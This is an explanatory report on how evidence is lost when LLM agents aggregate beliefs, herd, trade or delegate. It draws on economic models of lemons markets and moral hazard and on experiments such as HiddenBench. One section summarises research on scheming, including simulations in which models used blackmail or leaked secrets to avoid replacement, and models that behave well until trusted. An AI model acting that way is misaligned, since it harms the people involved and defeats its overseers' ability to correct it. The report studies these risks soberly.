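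Designers rarely know which conditions hold, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether one set of training weights can reduce the error across a range of them. They divide the population into a majority and a minority, each of which listens mostly to its own members. If the majority makes up two thirds of the population and links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups, the majority has 76% of the influence instead of 67%. Training weights count as a robust improvement if they reduce the error at every level of segregation in the range and every level of reliance.

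They prove that if the aggregator updates faster than a certain threshold, practically no choice of training weights is a robust improvement, while a range of weights works if it updates more slowly. A fast aggregator trains on beliefs already distorted by the network and by its own earlier answers, whereas a slow one stays closer to the original signals. As ρ approaches 1, the final belief approaches the weighted average of those signals, whatever the network looks like.

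Slow updating therefore increases the effect of the designer's choice of weights, good or bad. In the first example, when the aggregator is trained only on the agent with a signal of 0, raising persistence from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the final belief from 2.5 to 0.8, even further from the benchmark.

The theorem applies to ranges that include very strong segregation. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range must extend to links more than 40 times as likely within groups as between them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this condition as sufficient but not necessary. They use no data, so the threshold doesn't translate into a number of weeks between training runs.

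Giving the minority extra weight is also an unreliable remedy. When reliance is low and equal in both groups, the extra weight helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. It overcorrects if the groups mix freely. If they hardly mix, the minority's beliefs reach the majority mainly through the aggregator, which then gives those beliefs too much influence.

### One aggregator or several

The alternative is local aggregators, each trained on the people who know about one topic. Acemoglu and colleagues model two topics and two groups, with each group informed about only one of the topics. They prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator. Replacing them with one global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the same training weights are used for both topics. Giving the first group more weight improves learning on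 the topic it knows but worsens learning on the other.

In a variation on the two-agent example, the correct answer is 10. Only the first agent knows this, while the second has no information and starts at 0. By themselves, they would settle at 5, but an aggregator trained only on the first agent raises that to 7.5. This local training was harmful when both agents had equally good evidence, but it helps here because only one of them has any.

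The result depends on treating an uninformed agent's belief as 0 instead of as no opinion, which lowers the average and makes a global aggregator look worse. Someone also has to know which group is informed about which topic. In the brake-parts case, they would have to know in advance that the fifth agent had the inspection report.

### Agents that get most of the attention

Even without an aggregator, a few agents can end up with most of the influence. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* distinguishes the messages an agent receives from those that affect its belief. Each source gets a score s, which is higher if the reader sees more of its messages and if the source is prominent in the network. A reader then divides its attention among sources in proportion to:

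s^(1/w)

where w is the width of its attention. Take two sources with scores of 0.6 and 0.4. At a width of 1, they get 60% and 40% of the reader's attention. At a width of 0.3, they get 79% and 21%, and at a width of 3 the split is nearly even.

The paper measures the result by the effective sample size, the number of equally influential agents whose combined estimate would be as accurate as the whole population's. The agents' evidence here is independent, but most of it has too little influence, whereas agents in the earlier calculation of effective numbers counted for less because they made the same errors. If one source is the most prominent for all the others and attention is narrow enough, the effective sample size is at most 8, even in a population of a million.

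Wider attention fixes this only if influence can run in both directions along every link and every agent has the same number of links. An orchestrator with ten workers that talk only to it fails the second condition. By the paper's formula, the orchestrator ends up with half the total influence after a long exchange, and the 11 agents are worth only 3.6 equally influential ones. With a hundred workers, the figure is still just under 4. So if an orchestrator starts with an error, adding workers does little to outweigh it.

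The proposed remedy penalizes attention to any source that gets more than its share, so readers give that source less weight, until all sources have equal influence. In a controlled test and in modified versions of three existing benchmarks, agents herded when their attention was narrow, and the penalty reduced the herding. But equal influence is best only when the sources are equally well informed. The agent with the inspection report should have more influence than the four without one.

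### Whether LLM agents correct early errors

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, ran the largest of these experiments on LLMs. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 study by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. The 2006 study divided some participants into eight groups, called worlds, and showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Other participants saw no counts, so their choices showed how popular each song would be without the influence of others' choices.

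The new version used 13 models and 168,480 agents, each with an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently. Each model also had sixteen worlds of 720 agents. In eight of them, agents saw a running count of recommendations (weak influence). In the other eight, they saw the counts in a list sorted from most to least popular (strong influence).

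The researchers measured how far each world's recommendations departed from the independent ones, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is a song's share of recommendations in that world and q is its share among independent agents. D is zero if the shares are the same. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence.

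Worlds that used the same model and the same songs also ended up with different favourites. This unpredictability was modestly above the human level among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and more than twice as high among the others.

To find out where the favourites came from, Hashemi and colleagues compared the recommendations of each world's first 30 agents with those of later agents. They also compared each song's popularity in that world with what they call its appeal, which is its popularity among independent agents.

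| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

In the extreme case, Google's small Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the later choices correlated almost perfectly with those of the first 30 agents (0.998) and hardly at all with appeal (0.118). Herding explains only part of this. Agents that run on one model have similar tastes, so the first 30 would resemble the rest to some extent even if no agent saw the counts. Under strong influence, the reasoning models' choices also stayed closer to appeal than people's did.

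The test of self-correction compared the first half of each world's recommendations with the second. If a world corrects itself, the later choices should match appeal more closely. They did in 15 of the 16 human worlds. The average correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. In the LLM worlds, the correlation rose in some and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. These worlds might still have corrected themselves if they had run for longer.

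More capable models were less susceptible. Across the 13 models, scores on a general capability index correlated with divergence at −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. The models also differed in size, design and training, so capability may not be the cause. Lower susceptibility did not ensure that a model's worlds corrected themselves.

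The comparison with humans is rough because the experiments differed in several ways. People listened to songs by real bands, while the agents read newly generated lyrics. People could sample and download as many songs as they liked, while the agents had to recommend exactly four. Under weak influence, people saw the songs in a grid and the agents saw them in a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark, and say that a matched experiment with people is needed to rule out these differences as the explanation. One difference probably makes the models look better by comparison. People tend to choose whatever is near the top of a list, so some of the human herding under strong influence may have been a response to position rather than popularity.

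The agents also had to choose four songs from titles and counts alone, and a song that nobody picked could not get a recommendation. When the researchers let agents pick 12 songs, divergence and unpredictability fell, though the main patterns remained. The agents' limited information may help explain why Arghal and colleagues found something different in their car simulation, where each agent had a private message of known accuracy about a question with a right answer. Those agents reacted too strongly to messages that contradicted their prior and too weakly to those that agreed with it, so it took a stronger public belief to start a cascade than it would with Bayesian agents.

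Song recommendations have no right answer, and every world began with counts of zero, so the experiment shows that a lead gained by chance can last, but not how agents would treat a false belief planted at the start. Hashemi and colleagues review other studies that come closer to testing this. In one, researchers set the initial popularity of options on a question-and-answer platform, and the models shifted towards the more popular ones. In another, wrong answers from agreeing peers caused more harmful changes to the models' answers than right answers caused helpful ones.

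### Larger groups

In the song worlds, chance decided much of the outcome. Flint et al. found that chance can matter less as a group grows, without the outcome coming closer to what the individual agents prefer. In their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game continues until the whole group uses the same word.

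To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word in a pair for all 1,365 possible memory states, then sampled the agents' choices from these probabilities. They used four models and 11 word pairs known to bring out bias, such as "man" and "woman".

In groups of 24, interaction sometimes amplified a preference that individual agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. It could also reverse a preference. Agents running on Meta's Llama individually favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more came to favour "gay". Groups running on different models could also settle on opposite words even when their individual agents had almost identical leanings. With the pair "her" and "his", two models' groups settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

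GPT-4o agents started out neutral between "White" and "African". The larger the group, the more often it settled on "African":

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few lucky early matches can fill every agent's memory with one word. Such luck averages out in a large group, so the outcome there depends on how the model responds to its memory. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A pilot with ten agents could therefore be a misleading guide to how a system with a thousand would behave.

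The song worlds remained unpredictable even with hundreds of agents, probably because early choices stayed in the count. Each song agent acted once and saw a count of all earlier recommendations, whereas agents in the word game met repeatedly and remembered only their last five encounters. Early errors may therefore last longer in a permanent public record than in private memories.

The word game is also highly simplified, since all the agents in a group run on one model, any agent can meet any other, and neither word is correct. Flint et al. again found that larger groups were more predictable when the agents gave short reasons for their choices, but they have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that version.

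Their analysis of very large groups suggests when a shared false start would last. Most combinations of model and words fell into two types. In the first, only agreement on the group's usual favourite was stable, so if every agent began with the other word in its memory, a few deviations would be enough to start the group moving away from it. In the second, agreement on either word was stable, and a large group that began with the less favoured word would keep it. A single agent's first choice would not show which type a group was, because the types differ in how agents respond once their memories are full.

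## Why unequal information makes trade and delegation fail

Agents that vote, average their estimates or copy one another lose evidence by accident. When agents trade, or one works for another, the better-informed side may gain by withholding what it knows. The classic results come from economics and apply to AI agents only if the agents or their owners respond to incentives.

### A market with no workable price

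Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described a used-car market in which owners know the quality of their cars but buyers know only the average. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 (Akerlof used 0 to 2). A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold, for an average gain of 25.

Suppose the price is p, and p is no more than 100. Owners whose cars are worth more than p to them keep them. The cars on offer therefore have an average quality of p/2, and a buyer values the average one at:

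1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

At any positive price up to 100, the average car offered is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody buys. Above 100, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only 75 to a buyer. No cars are sold at any positive price, so the whole gain from trade is lost.

We can picture the market emptying in steps. Buyers who expect an average car offer 75. Owners of cars above 75 withdraw, the average quality falls to 37.5, and buyers offer about 56. Each round cuts the offer by a quarter. *Adverse selection* occurs when sellers withdraw good products because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones.

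The gain from trade is lost because owners know more than buyers about the quality of their cars. Akerlof notes that trade goes ahead if both sides have the same estimates of quality. If owners knew as little as buyers, each owner would value a car at 50 and each buyer at 75, so every car would sell.

The market collapses completely because quality ranges down to zero and buyers value cars at less than twice what owners do. With other figures, the market may only shrink. Akerlof chose used cars because they are easy to picture, and said the example was not meant to be realistic. He also used the idea to explain why Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance. When an insurer raises its premium to cover sick customers, healthy ones leave first, so the remaining applicants are sicker on average.

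Akerlof also concluded that dishonesty harms the market by driving away honest business, in addition to the money that cheated buyers lose. In the car example, nobody is cheated because nobody buys, so the entire loss comes from trades that never happen and would not appear in a count of frauds.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the lemons model to public directories in which AI agents advertise their skills. In its example, a planning agent reviewing a contract delegates a summary of the indemnity clauses to an agent from a directory. That agent runs on a cheaper language model, which writes fluent legal prose but doesn't reliably track which party indemnifies which. If planning agents can't tell such an agent from a good one, they will pay only what average work is worth, and developers whose better agents cost more to run will withdraw them.

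### How a false prior can empty a market

In Akerlof's model, buyers know how common each level of quality is. AI buyers might take that information from a central prior, such as a rating service's estimate, which could be wrong. In an example made up for this report, good items are worth 100 to their sellers and 120 to buyers, and bad ones are worth 40 to sellers and 50 to buyers. Buyers cannot tell them apart and compete with each other, so they bid the price up to what they think an average item is worth.

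Suppose 75% of items are good but the prior says 60%. Buyers offer:

0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 50 = 92

Sellers of good items want at least 100, so they leave. If everything had sold, the average gain would have been 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 10, or 17.5 per item. Good items account for 15 of that, which is lost when their sellers leave. Buyers who realise only bad items are left will lower their offer to 50, but this only changes who gets the remaining 2.5.

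If the figures are reversed, so that 60% of items are good but the prior is 75%, buyers offer 102.5 and everything sells. The average item is worth only 92 to them, so they overpay by 10.5 on average.

| True share of good items | Share in the prior | First offer | What sells | Gain per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 102.5 | Everything | 17.5 of 17.5 |
| 75% | 60% | 92 | Bad items only | 2.5 of 17.5 |
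| 60% | 75% | 102.5 | Everything | 16 of 16 |
| 60% | 60% | 92 | Bad items only | 4 of 16 |

The last two rows show that a false prior can raise the total gain, here from 4 to 16, but sellers gain 26.5 per item while buyers lose 10.5. As in the vote on the shipment of brake parts, the effect changes abruptly at a threshold. Good items stay on the market only if the stated share of good items is at least 5/7, or about 71.4%, so a prior of 72% keeps them and a prior of 71% drives them all out.

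The damage depends on the prior being central. In the second row, a single buyer who knew the true share could offer just over 100, attract every seller, and receive items worth 102.5 on average. Competition from that buyer would bring the good items back to the market. If all the buyers take their estimate of the share from one service, nobody makes that offer.

The two errors also produce different evidence. When the prior is too low, only bad items sell, so a service that updates the prior from completed sales will lower it further. Nobody learns about the good items, just as nobody in Gao and Bai's hiring game learned about the candidates who were never hired. When the prior is too high, buyers see both good and bad items and can discover that only 60% are good, but correcting the prior then drives the good items out of the market.

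### Grading items in public

A trusted source can do better than a convenient falsehood by publishing evidence about individual items. Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras (2025), in *Persuasion in Lemons Markets*, a preliminary draft, study a designer who commits in advance to a rule for grading items in public. The price p after each grade must satisfy:

p = expected quality, given the grade and given that the seller accepts p

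Quality here means what the item is worth to a buyer. The second condition matters because a seller's willingness to trade is evidence about the item's quality. Buyers who offer 92 in the example above learn something about the item when a seller accepts.

The same approach repairs the market in which 60% of items are good, without misleading anyone. Suppose a grader takes 100 items, 60 good and 40 bad, and labels 16 of the bad ones "poor" and everything else "standard". The standard group has 60 good items and 24 bad ones, worth 100 on average. Buyers who know the grading rule pay 100 for standard items and 50 for poor ones, so they don't overpay, and the market achieves the full gain of 16 per item.

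Grading everything accurately would achieve the same total here, because every trade is worthwhile. In the main model of Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, the worst items are worth less to buyers than to sellers, so the best grading depends on the designer's aims. In their two-quality example, rescaled to 100, good items cost 50 to supply and are worth 100 to buyers. Bad items, which make up three quarters of the market, cost 12.5 and are worth nothing to buyers. Without grades, buyers would pay at most 25, and nothing would sell. With full disclosure, only the good items sell, and the gain averages 12.5 per item on the market. If the designer instead gives all the good items and an equal number of bad ones the same grade, half of all items sell, at a price of 50, but the average gain falls to 9.4.

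A designer who cares only about the total gain should therefore reveal everything, while a marketplace that collects a flat fee on each sale would prefer the mixed grade. These results assume that the designer follows its rule and that buyers know the rule and the true mix of items. A service that got the mix wrong would bring back the earlier problem.

### Bargaining over private limits

Trade can fail even when nobody doubts the item's quality. A supplier knows the lowest price it would accept, a manufacturer knows the highest price it would pay, and each has a reason to misstate its limit.

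*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no bargaining procedure can ensure that a seller and a buyer trade a single item whenever the buyer values it more, unless an outsider adds money or one side takes part at an expected loss. The theorem assumes that each side knows its own value for the item but only the range and probabilities of the other's. It also assumes that the two values are independent, every value within each range is possible, the ranges overlap, and both sides are risk-neutral.

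The theorem covers every procedure, from a single offer to months of haggling, because of the *revelation principle*. A broker could replace any procedure by asking both sides for their values and then doing what each would have done. If either side could gain by lying to the broker, its original behaviour would not have been its best choice. A proof therefore only has to cover brokers to whom both sides tell the truth.

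Getting truthful reports from both sides costs the broker money. Suppose the item is worth 60 to the seller and 80 to the buyer. The broker could charge the buyer 60, the lowest value the buyer could have reported and still bought the item, and pay the seller 80, the highest value the seller could have reported and still sold it. Neither side's price depends on its own report, so neither gains by lying, but the broker loses 20. When both values are uniformly distributed over the same range, Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula gives a minimum subsidy equal, on average, to the entire gain from trade.

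Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are both uniform between 0 and 120, and each side names a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 30 and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 10. A seller with a value of 60 then asks for 70 and a buyer with a value of 80 offers about 63, so they don't trade, even though trading would produce a gain of 20. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 30, a quarter of the range. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure achieves a higher expected gain without a subsidy.

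To find the share of the gain that survives, let g be the difference between the buyer's value and the seller's, as a fraction of the range. For positive differences its probability density is 1 − g. The expected gain if every worthwhile trade happened would be:

∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/6

Counting only differences of at least a quarter gives:

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of g(1 − g) dg = 9/64

The ratio is 9/64 ÷ 1/6 = 27/32, or about 84%. Seven of every 16 worthwhile trades fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

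Simple rules can come fairly close to this. A price fixed in advance at 60, which either side can refuse, achieves 75% of the possible gain and gives nobody a reason to lie. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. A broker who maximises its own profit can lose more of the gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that such a broker lets the two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least half of the range. This achieves half of the possible gain, and the broker keeps half of that.

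The theorem holds only under certain conditions. If everyone knows that the seller's value lies between 40 and 60 and the buyer's between 70 and 90, a price of 65 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite also describe a case where the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, although the ranges overlap. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that an item's value to someone doesn't depend on how much money they have, and finds that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible. A later version of the paper cites many results showing that the inefficiency disappears as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, so the theorem is most worrying for one-to-one deals.

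Hidden quality and private limits can also occur together. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) considers an item whose quality is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Only the seller knows the quality, and each side privately knows how much it values quality. The seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Sellers of good items must ask for more than they would like, because sellers of poor items would copy a lower price. In one equilibrium, trade achieves two thirds of the possible gain.

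Much less of the gain from trade may survive if sellers occasionally receive bad news about their items. In another example from Durvasula and Roughgarden, buyers assume that anyone willing to sell has had bad news, so they offer little. Sellers with good news then stay away, which makes the assumption correct. The rarer the bad news, the smaller the share of the possible gain achieved in this equilibrium, though the same market also has much better equilibria. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that, under certain conditions on the distributions, the share is always at least π²/(4e), where π is the probability of the worst news and e is about 2.718. When π is one half, this lower bound is only 2.3% of the possible gain.

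### Work that nobody can watch

Economists call the problem of hidden action *moral hazard*. The party that delegates is the *principal* and the party that does the work is the *agent*, whether or not either is an AI system.

Suppose a manufacturer hires an outside firm's AI agent to inspect a batch of brake parts. A careful inspection costs the firm 10 in computing time, while recording "passed" without inspecting costs it nothing. Careful inspection cuts the chance of a customer complaint from 25% to 5%. A complaint costs the manufacturer 200, so the inspection saves it 40 on average, well above the inspection's cost of 10.

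If the manufacturer pays a flat fee of 15, the firm makes 5 by inspecting and 15 by skipping the work. The manufacturer can foresee this, so it doesn't hire the firm, and both lose a worthwhile deal.

It could instead pay a bonus b only if nobody complains. Careful work raises the chance of the bonus from 75% to 95%, so the firm will do it if:

b × (0.95 − 0.75) ≥ 10

The bonus must be at least 50. The firm would collect it 95% of the time, mostly for batches that would have been sound anyway. The average cost would be 47.5, which is more than the 40 that the inspection saves.

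A penalty solves this. If the manufacturer pays 15 when there is no complaint and collects 40 when there is one, the firm makes 2.25 on average by inspecting and 1.25 by skipping. The manufacturer pays only 12.25 on average. However, this works only if the firm is able and willing to pay the penalty. An AI agent with no money cannot pay, so its operator has to be liable.

The manufacturer could also repeat one inspection in five, at an average cost of 2 per batch, and charge the firm more than 50 whenever the repeat shows that it skipped the work. This is cheap, but the manufacturer must be able to prove that the firm didn't do the inspection.

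A bonus works better when more is at stake. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* gives the example of a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard an employee works. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find, rather than a $500 one, from one third to two thirds. A $100 bonus for the larger find raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. A $30 bonus would be enough to offset the employee's stated effort cost of 10.

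### What the remedies require

Akerlof shared the 2001 prize in economics with Michael Spence, who studied signalling, and Joseph Stiglitz, who studied screening. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) credited the three with transforming how economists think about markets. Their remedies all make it unprofitable for a bad seller to pose as a good one.

With *signalling*, the informed side acts first, by doing something that would cost a bad seller too much to imitate. Suppose that, in the market for good and bad items, a demanding audit costs a good seller 15 and a bad seller 75. The good seller receives 120 and has 105 left, which is better than keeping an item worth 100. A bad seller who passed the audit would have 45 left, less than the 50 it can get honestly. Only good sellers therefore take the audit, but it uses up 15 of the 20 that could have been gained from trading each good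 item. Signalling also depends on the signal being harder for bad sellers to send. An AI agent can list a skill in a directory just as easily whether or not it has the skill, so the listing is almost no evidence.

A warranty wastes less, because the money goes to the buyer. Suppose good items fail 5% of the time and bad ones 50%, and a seller promises to pay 160 if the item fails. On a good item that promise is worth 8 on average, so buyers will pay 128 and the seller keeps 120 after the average claim. The seller of a bad item who made the same promise would pay out 80 on average and keep 48, so it would rather sell without a warranty for 50. Every item sells, and the price no longer depends on anyone's prior about the share of good items.

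For the warranty to work, buyers must know the two failure rates, which could themselves come from a faulty central source. Both sides also need an agreed way to establish that an item failed, the seller must still be there to pay, and the buyer must not be able to profit by breaking the item.

In *screening*, the uninformed side moves first. A buyer can offer 128 with the warranty or 50 without it, and sellers then sort themselves by which offer they accept. A planning agent could test candidates by asking them to summarise five clauses for which it already has correct summaries. An agent that is right 95% of the time would get all five right in 77% of cases, and one that is right half the time would do so in 3%. But the test is a reliable guide only if the clauses resemble the real work and the candidate does that work as carefully as it did the test.

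Reputation replaces a legal promise with the threat of lost business. Akerlof described a brand name as letting customers retaliate by no longer buying. In the same market, a seller gains 20 by selling a good item for 120 and 80 by selling a bad one at that price. Cheating therefore earns an extra 60, so it is profitable unless the seller would lose more than three later sales worth 20 each. For the threat to work, buyers must also discover the fraud, tell others, and recognise the seller next time. The threat is therefore weak against a developer that can relaunch a failed agent under a new name.

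*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates a market for AI systems in which reputation has little chance to work. Users learn how good a system is by using it, but the market is so large that this barely helps them choose the next one. Reputation is even weaker for a *credence good*, a service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, even after the sale. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) ran experiments in which LLM agents traded such services.

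Licensing excludes the worst sellers. If Akerlof's market barred every car with quality below 34, the remaining cars would average 67, worth 100.5 to a buyer. All of them could then sell, achieving about 22 of the 25 in possible gains. But someone has to measure quality well enough to enforce the limit. Akerlof warned that institutions that deal with uncertain quality tend to concentrate power. Buyers who rely on the same certifier also share its mistakes.

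### Do AI agents fit the models?

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* bases its case on hidden information and diverging goals. Each sub-agent reads material that its supervisor never sees. The supervisor could ask for all of it, but an LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose information in long texts. Reading a model's internal calculations is even harder, and a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

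The paper's evidence for diverging goals comes mainly from tests of *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. It cites simulations reported by Anthropic, in which models from every developer tested sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when that was their only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These results show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

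The paper sorts scheming into two categories from economics. A model that acts against its principal now and hides it is a case of moral hazard. A model that behaves well until it is trusted, then exploits that trust, is a case of adverse selection, because it conceals what type of model it is. The paper acknowledges that this division is less clear than in economics, since nobody has settled what counts as a contract with an LLM. It suggests treating a model's public release as the moment the contract is made.

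The paper also answers three objections. One is that people often fail to maximise their own interests, so there is no reason to expect LLMs to. The paper replies that rationality is a useful simplification, and suits LLM agents better than people because developers train them to optimise an objective. But a model trained on one objective will not necessarily respond to a new reward offered in its instructions. A bonus in the inspection example works because the outside firm wants money. When agents have different owners, the economics applies to those owners, however the agents work internally. When one company runs both the supervisor and the sub-agents, a bonus may have no effect, and the company would do better to change the model, its instructions or its checks.

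Another objection is that better technology will let AI systems observe one another fully. The paper argues that seeing a model's internal state doesn't reveal its intentions, and that monitoring will continue to take significant resources, because otherwise there would be little reason to delegate. That last claim is too strong, since a supervisor may delegate to save time or to use a specialised tool, even if checking the results would take few resources. Repeating one inspection in five also shows that deterrence doesn't require full observation.

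The remaining objection is that the economists' remedies may not work as well on AI systems. The paper describes two options, restricting what agents can do and rewarding them for costly effort, but doesn't show that they work on LLMs. It also leaves open how to get agents to reveal their capabilities and what a suitable contract would look like.

### The case for cheaper proof

AI agents might avoid some of these problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, a call for research proposals, describes unequal information as a prime cause of failed cooperation but suggests that AI agents could overcome difficulties that humans face. They can process a great deal of information, and other agents might be able to inspect their code. Hammond and colleagues also propose giving agents new ways to disclose and verify what they know.

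The economic argument for disclosure is the reverse of Akerlof's. If sellers can prove their cars' quality for free, the owner of the best car will do so. This lowers the average quality of the cars whose sellers stay silent, which gives the owner of the next-best car a reason to disclose, and so on. Eventually buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality.

How well this works depends on the cost of proof. In Akerlof's market, suppose a proof costs 10 and buyers compete to pay 1.5x for a car of proven quality x. Selling then gains the owner 0.5x before the cost of proof, so owners of cars with quality above 20 prove it and sell, while the rest find no buyers. After subtracting the cost of the proofs, the market achieves 16 of the possible 25 in gains from trade. If a proof costs 1, it achieves 24. Cheaper verification could therefore restore most of the trade even if agents remain entirely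 selfish.

Better bargaining skill would not raise the limit of 27/32, which holds for every procedure as long as neither side can prove its value. The limit no longer applies if both sides can prove their values, but an agent may hesitate to reveal its value if the other side can then take the whole gain. Hammond and colleagues point to work by DiGiovanni and Clifton on *conditional* disclosure, in which an agent reveals its information only with a guarantee that this won't leave it worse off. This can make additional efficient outcomes possible.

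Agents are also limited in what they can prove. A manufacturer's agent might show that its instructions allow it to pay up to 90, but the manufacturer could have written 90 while being willing to pay 110. Similarly, an agent selling a used car can reveal its entire memory and still prove only what its owner told it. The other side needs proof of the manufacturer's real limit or the car's actual condition.

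A buyer can test software more thoroughly than it could test a car. It can run a copy on a thousand test cases, and that copy can be identical to the one it will use. The buyer loses this advantage if the seller keeps the model on its own servers and can switch to a cheaper one after the test.

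## Evidence: do cooperating agents share what only some of them know?

Agents on one team gain nothing by keeping useful facts from each other, unlike a seller who hides a fault from a buyer. So if they still decide worse than a single agent with all the facts, exploitation cannot be the reason. In several experiments, LLM teams did decide worse, sometimes far worse. In one, however, a team did better when its designers divided the evidence on purpose.

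### How a hidden profile works

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of test in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). In a simulated political caucus, each group member read a partial description of the candidates that was slanted against the best one. Together the members had enough information to identify the best candidate, but after discussion the groups tended to choose whoever had the most support at the start.

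The same thing can happen with three agents and two suppliers of brake parts:

| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A charges less | A | All three agents |
| Supplier A delivers faster | A | All three agents |
| Supplier B's parts last longer | B | Agent 1 |
| Supplier B's batches fail less often | B | Agent 2 |
| Supplier B replaces faulty parts for free | B | Agent 3 |

Suppose both suppliers start out equally likely to be the better choice, and each fact independently doubles the odds in favour of one of them. Each agent knows the two shared facts for A and one private fact for B, so its odds for A are 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2, or 67%. With all five facts, the odds for A are 4 × 1/8 = 1/2, or 33%. The agents all favour A, and hearing one another's opinions only reassures them. If one agent mentions its private fact, the other two move to 50%. An agent needs all three private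 facts before it prefers B.

Cooperating agents are unlikely to share all their private facts, because only one agent can mention each. If each of three agents has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact it knows, a fact they all know comes up 78% of the time, and a private fact 40% of the time. If each agent has one private fact, all three come up in only 6% of discussions. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on controlling communication between agents, cites a 2012 meta-analysis of experiments with people, which found that groups discussed much more shared than private information and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

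### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for LLMs. The researchers wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and kept 57 of another 200 that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote. A task qualified only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time with all the facts, and at most 20% of the time with only the shared facts and one private fact.

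In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has well-supplied hotels, and that East Town lies beyond a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has a driveway, a school without much privacy, and walking trails that a mudslide has blocked. Each leader has one private fact:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
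- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel, so the answer is North Hill. This task is harder than choosing a supplier, because a private fact may mean little until it is combined with someone else's. A leader who knows only about the fire has no reason to connect it with the tunnel, and may not think it worth mentioning.

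The agents vote, take turns to speak, and vote again. They are instructed to write messages of one or two sentences and aren't told that the others have different facts. The researchers ran each task ten times on each of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, and measured the share of agents that chose correctly.

Groups scored 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%. Guessing at random among the three places in the evacuation task would be right a third of the time. Discussion usually helped, since only 8% to 22% of the first votes were right, depending on the model.

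Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with discussion raising its accuracy from 21.7% to 67.1%, compared with 98.1% when it had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0% after discussion. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ended 75 percentage points below its score with all the facts, and GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that solved the tasks well alone therefore didn't reliably solve them well in a group. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

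The researchers also gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for up to 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

| | First vote, scattered facts | After discussion, scattered facts | All the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

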